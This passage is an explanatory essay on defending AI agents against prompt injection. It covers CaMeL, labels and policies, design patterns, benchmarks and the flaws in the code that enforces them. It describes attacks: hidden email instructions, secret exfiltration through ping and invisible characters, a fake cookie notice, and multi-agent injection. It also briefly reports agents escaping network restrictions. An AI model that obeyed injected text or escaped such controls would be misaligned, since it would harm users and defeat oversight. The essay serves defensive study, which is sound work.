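The firm also has to open each such email in a fresh conversation, because a stranger has no right to read what the employee and the assistant discussed earlier.

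The assistant keeps all its functions when the employee asks about material that only employees wrote. But the firm's files also include documents from outside, and a search can bring one in halfway through a task. An assistant that followed the rule strictly would then lose its tools before finishing.

### How CaMeL works

Willison had proposed a way around this in 2023, which was to split the work between two models. One has tools but sees only the user's request. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this idea into a working system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows it through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

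1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. It has not seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted source. Anything the program computes from it gets the same label.
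5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the user has not marked the address as trusted, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a thief. Even if the reading model obeys, it can only return an address, and no line of the program forwards the inbox. It could still return the thief's address instead of Bob's, which was a weakness in Willison's original proposal. The labels and the policy in the last two steps deal with this weakness.

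According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each label records a value's permitted readers as well as its sources. A policy can therefore stop the program from sending a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to read it, even if the recipient's address is genuine.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, however an attacker words it. Its protection is much closer to that of a parameterised query than to that of a better-trained model, and the models it uses are as easy to mislead as before. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the user's own request can be trusted, so an employee who pastes a stranger's text into the request can still bring in hostile instructions.

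### How much usefulness the guarantee costs

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the material it reads contains hostile instructions. The defences included CaMeL, which they had to adapt to their test, and SecureClaw, their own less restrictive design.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
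|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 198 | 68 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |

By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 629 attempts would support only an upper limit of about 0.5% on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those tested. The case for CaMeL depends more on its design than on this count. However, it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

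SecureClaw remains more useful because its model can still change its plan as it works. A gateway replaces each confidential document with a reference number and a short summary, so the model never holds the document. When the model tries to send something, a policy engine must approve that exact request, including the recipient. A separate program then checks that nothing has changed since the approval, fetches the real document and sends it. But the summaries still carry some outside text to the model, and a hostile summary can steer the model towards an action the policy allows.

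Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds an unexpected result, while a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

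These figures leave out part of the loss in usefulness, because the researchers switched off the policies in the last step and tested only the fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Strong models may still need such protection, even if they resist every attack in a test. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 and never against an undefended GPT-5.5. But nobody had tailored those attacks to GPT-5.5, and the researchers cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model.

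### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for doing so. They doubt that an agent built to handle any task can offer reliable guarantees with today's models, so each pattern deliberately rules out some tasks.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
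|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model sees no results, and only picks from a fixed list of actions | It can't search flexibly or react to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | Results can't change which actions follow | It can't add a step that turns out to be necessary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must divide into simple questions about single documents |
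| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | It must plan without knowing what the text contains |
| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | Actions outside a program written in advance | The model must foresee every case the program will meet |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording can't influence the final answer, because the system deletes it first | The answer ignores details that the system did not carry over |

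Several of these patterns suit the email assistant fairly well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so following a fixed plan would usually make it only slightly less useful. An agent that writes software would lose more, because in their safest design it sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without explanations or examples.

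Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still, because the planning model has to prepare for pages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with many alternative branches, averaging 213 lines compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without restrictions, the restricted system succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

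### What companies introduced in 2026

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, takes the blunter approach of disabling features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that fixed rules switch off tools an attacker could use to steal data. Browsing shows only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users also lose agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

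Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model. Willison (2026), in *Lockdown Mode*, quotes a warning on OpenAI's help page that such text could still affect an answer's accuracy. OpenAI also says most users don't need the setting, so it evidently doesn't expect them to accept the loss of features.

Microsoft instead labels the content that an agent handles. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that Microsoft's toolkit for building agents now includes FIDES, which marks each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft has also built prototypes for its coding assistants. One aim is to stop an assistant from copying information from a private project into its reply to a stranger's request on a public project page. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes how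 labels can block such transfers without a person having to approve every step.

### Flaws in the enforcing code

But the code enforcing these limits can itself have zero-days. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's interpreter.

In the first example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, and later changes it to false unless a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a step that depends on the secret actually changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so "rich" keeps its public label. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

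The other leak came from code around the interpreter. When a policy blocked a program, this code let the system try again, and nothing tracked what the block revealed. Each attempt could reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about a secret. A 16-digit card number has 10^16 possible values, so 54 answers would identify it.

A stranger's email can't write the program, so these leaks may be hard to exploit from outside. They still show that researchers trying to build a secure interpreter can miss a way for data to leak. The "rich" example is a version of a problem computer scientists described decades ago.

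The problem was old, so it had known remedies. Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter and proved, with a computer checking each step, that untrusted or secret data cannot influence protected actions except through stated exceptions. Their proof covers every program in their language, including programs a model writes while the agent runs. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof does not cover every goal an attacker might have, and it allows a small amount of information to leak through whether a program finishes.

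Engineers can apply similar methods to the plans. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each of CaMeL's programs into a diagram of possible steps and check a rule along every path before any tool runs. For example, the rule might forbid disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path and writes a new plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. Still, a 50-line program is far easier to check than a model's billions of weights.

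Connections between correct parts can also fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. A hostile entry in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included the entry in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applications to an outsider. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

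The strongest version of this worry is that capable models will find such gaps themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped their network restrictions through a shared package service. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, reply that the restrictions covered direct connections but not requests the service made on the agents' behalf. They therefore argue for checking every route and keeping the checking code small. They also note that adding a prohibition cannot undo an earlier one, provided the enforcement still works. Retraining a model to avoid a further action could undo earlier restrictions.

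That reply is sound for a rule such as "send mail only to these addresses", which takes a few lines of code. It is weaker for the operating system and the large shared services that the rule depends on, like the one the July agents used.

### Harm without a forbidden action

Even perfect enforcement doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the agent. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's approved plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers also had a second model check what the first one saw, but their attacks got past that check too.

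The email assistant has the same weakness. An employee might ask it to tell the warehouse to release an order if the customer's bank has confirmed payment. A hostile email could make the reading model report a confirmation that never came, and the program would then tell the warehouse to release the order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an email makes the assistant hide confidential details in its reply as invisible characters, so an employee who read the draft carefully would still approve it.

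Restricting the form of each answer reduces this harm. In the map-reduce pattern, a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve with a convincing fake invoice. Firms already face a similar risk when people read their mail, and they have ordinary checks for it, such as looking at the bank account before releasing goods. Restricting the form doesn't work when the useful output is free text, such as a summary or a letter.

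### Permissions that people grant

Willison worries more about users. Somebody has to write and update CaMeL's policies, and he admits he finds such permissions hard to manage even after two decades in software security. If the assistant asks for approval too often, tired employees will approve everything. An employee with a deadline may also ask for a broad permission and never remove it.

Experts can also grant an agent too much permission. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running "ping", which tests a network connection. To find a server, ping first sends the server's name across the internet, so a hostile instruction could make the agent send an attacker a secret key hidden in that name.

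Labels reduce the number of requests, because the system needs to ask only when untrusted or private data is about to go somewhere it normally shouldn't. Administrators can also set limits that individual employees can't lift. After enough complaints, however, a firm could still restore all the assistant's permissions, and the limit would then fail even though the code works.

### One unknown flaw, before and after

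Suppose an employee can open 40,000 files, and a customer emails to ask when an order will arrive. The employee tells the assistant to reply with the delivery date. Suppose also that the customer knows a phrase that no tester has found and that makes any model obey an email completely.

Without restrictions, the assistant can search every file and write to anyone, so the worst outcome is the loss of all 40,000 files.

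With a fixed plan, the program finds the customer's order, has the reading model draft a reply, and sends it to the address on record. Ordinary code must look up the order by that address, because an attacker could put somebody else's order number in the email. The reading model receives only the email and one order file.

The firm could go further and let the reading model return only a date within the next year, which ordinary code puts into a standard sentence. The choice of date could still encode stolen data, but one of 365 dates can carry at most log₂ 365 bits, or about 8.5. Stealing a 1,000-byte note from the file this way would take at least 940 replies.

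| | No restrictions | Fixed plan | Fixed plan, date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the attacker can steal with one email | 40,000 files | One order file | 8.5 bits of one order file |
| Who can receive it | Anyone | The customer on record | The customer on record |
| Lies in the firm's name | Anything, to anyone | Anything, to that customer | A wrong date |
| What the assistant can no longer do | Nothing | Take steps that the email makes necessary | Answer any other question |

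The firm doesn't need to know the phrase, or how many others like it exist, to work out the last two columns. But the limits apply to each request, so 30 hostile emails could expose 30 order files. The firm also worked out these limits for a flaw in the model. If the attacker instead took over the inference server, the limits would hold only if the interpreter, file search and mail tool ran on other machines with their own passwords. SecureClaw has a separate sending program for this purpose, since Ma and Schmid assume an attacker may control everything on the model's side.

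### What would show that the limit holds

Benchmarks can't settle whether a limit on damage will hold at a real firm, because real firms have old shared services and impatient staff, and face attackers who can study the rules. To test its limit, a firm would first write it down, for example as "no email can expose more than one order file". It could then put unique fake records among its 40,000 files and watch for them outside the company. Finding one there would show that something had got past the limit, even if nobody knew how.

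A lack of losses would mean little unless attackers had misled the model. Blocked actions are some evidence that they had. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. If firms together recorded 300 cases in which hostile text fooled a model, and no loss exceeded the stated limit, they could say with 95% confidence that losses exceed the limit in fewer than about 1% of such cases. That estimate would hold only for similar attackers, so firms should also pay skilled outsiders who fully know the enforcing code's rules to attack it.

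Firms would also need to report whether they kept the restrictions. If most assistants still had their original limits after two years, and employees still found the assistants worth using, the loss of usefulness would be bearable. But if firms had given most assistants back free access to files and outside mail, the designs would have worked only in the laboratory.
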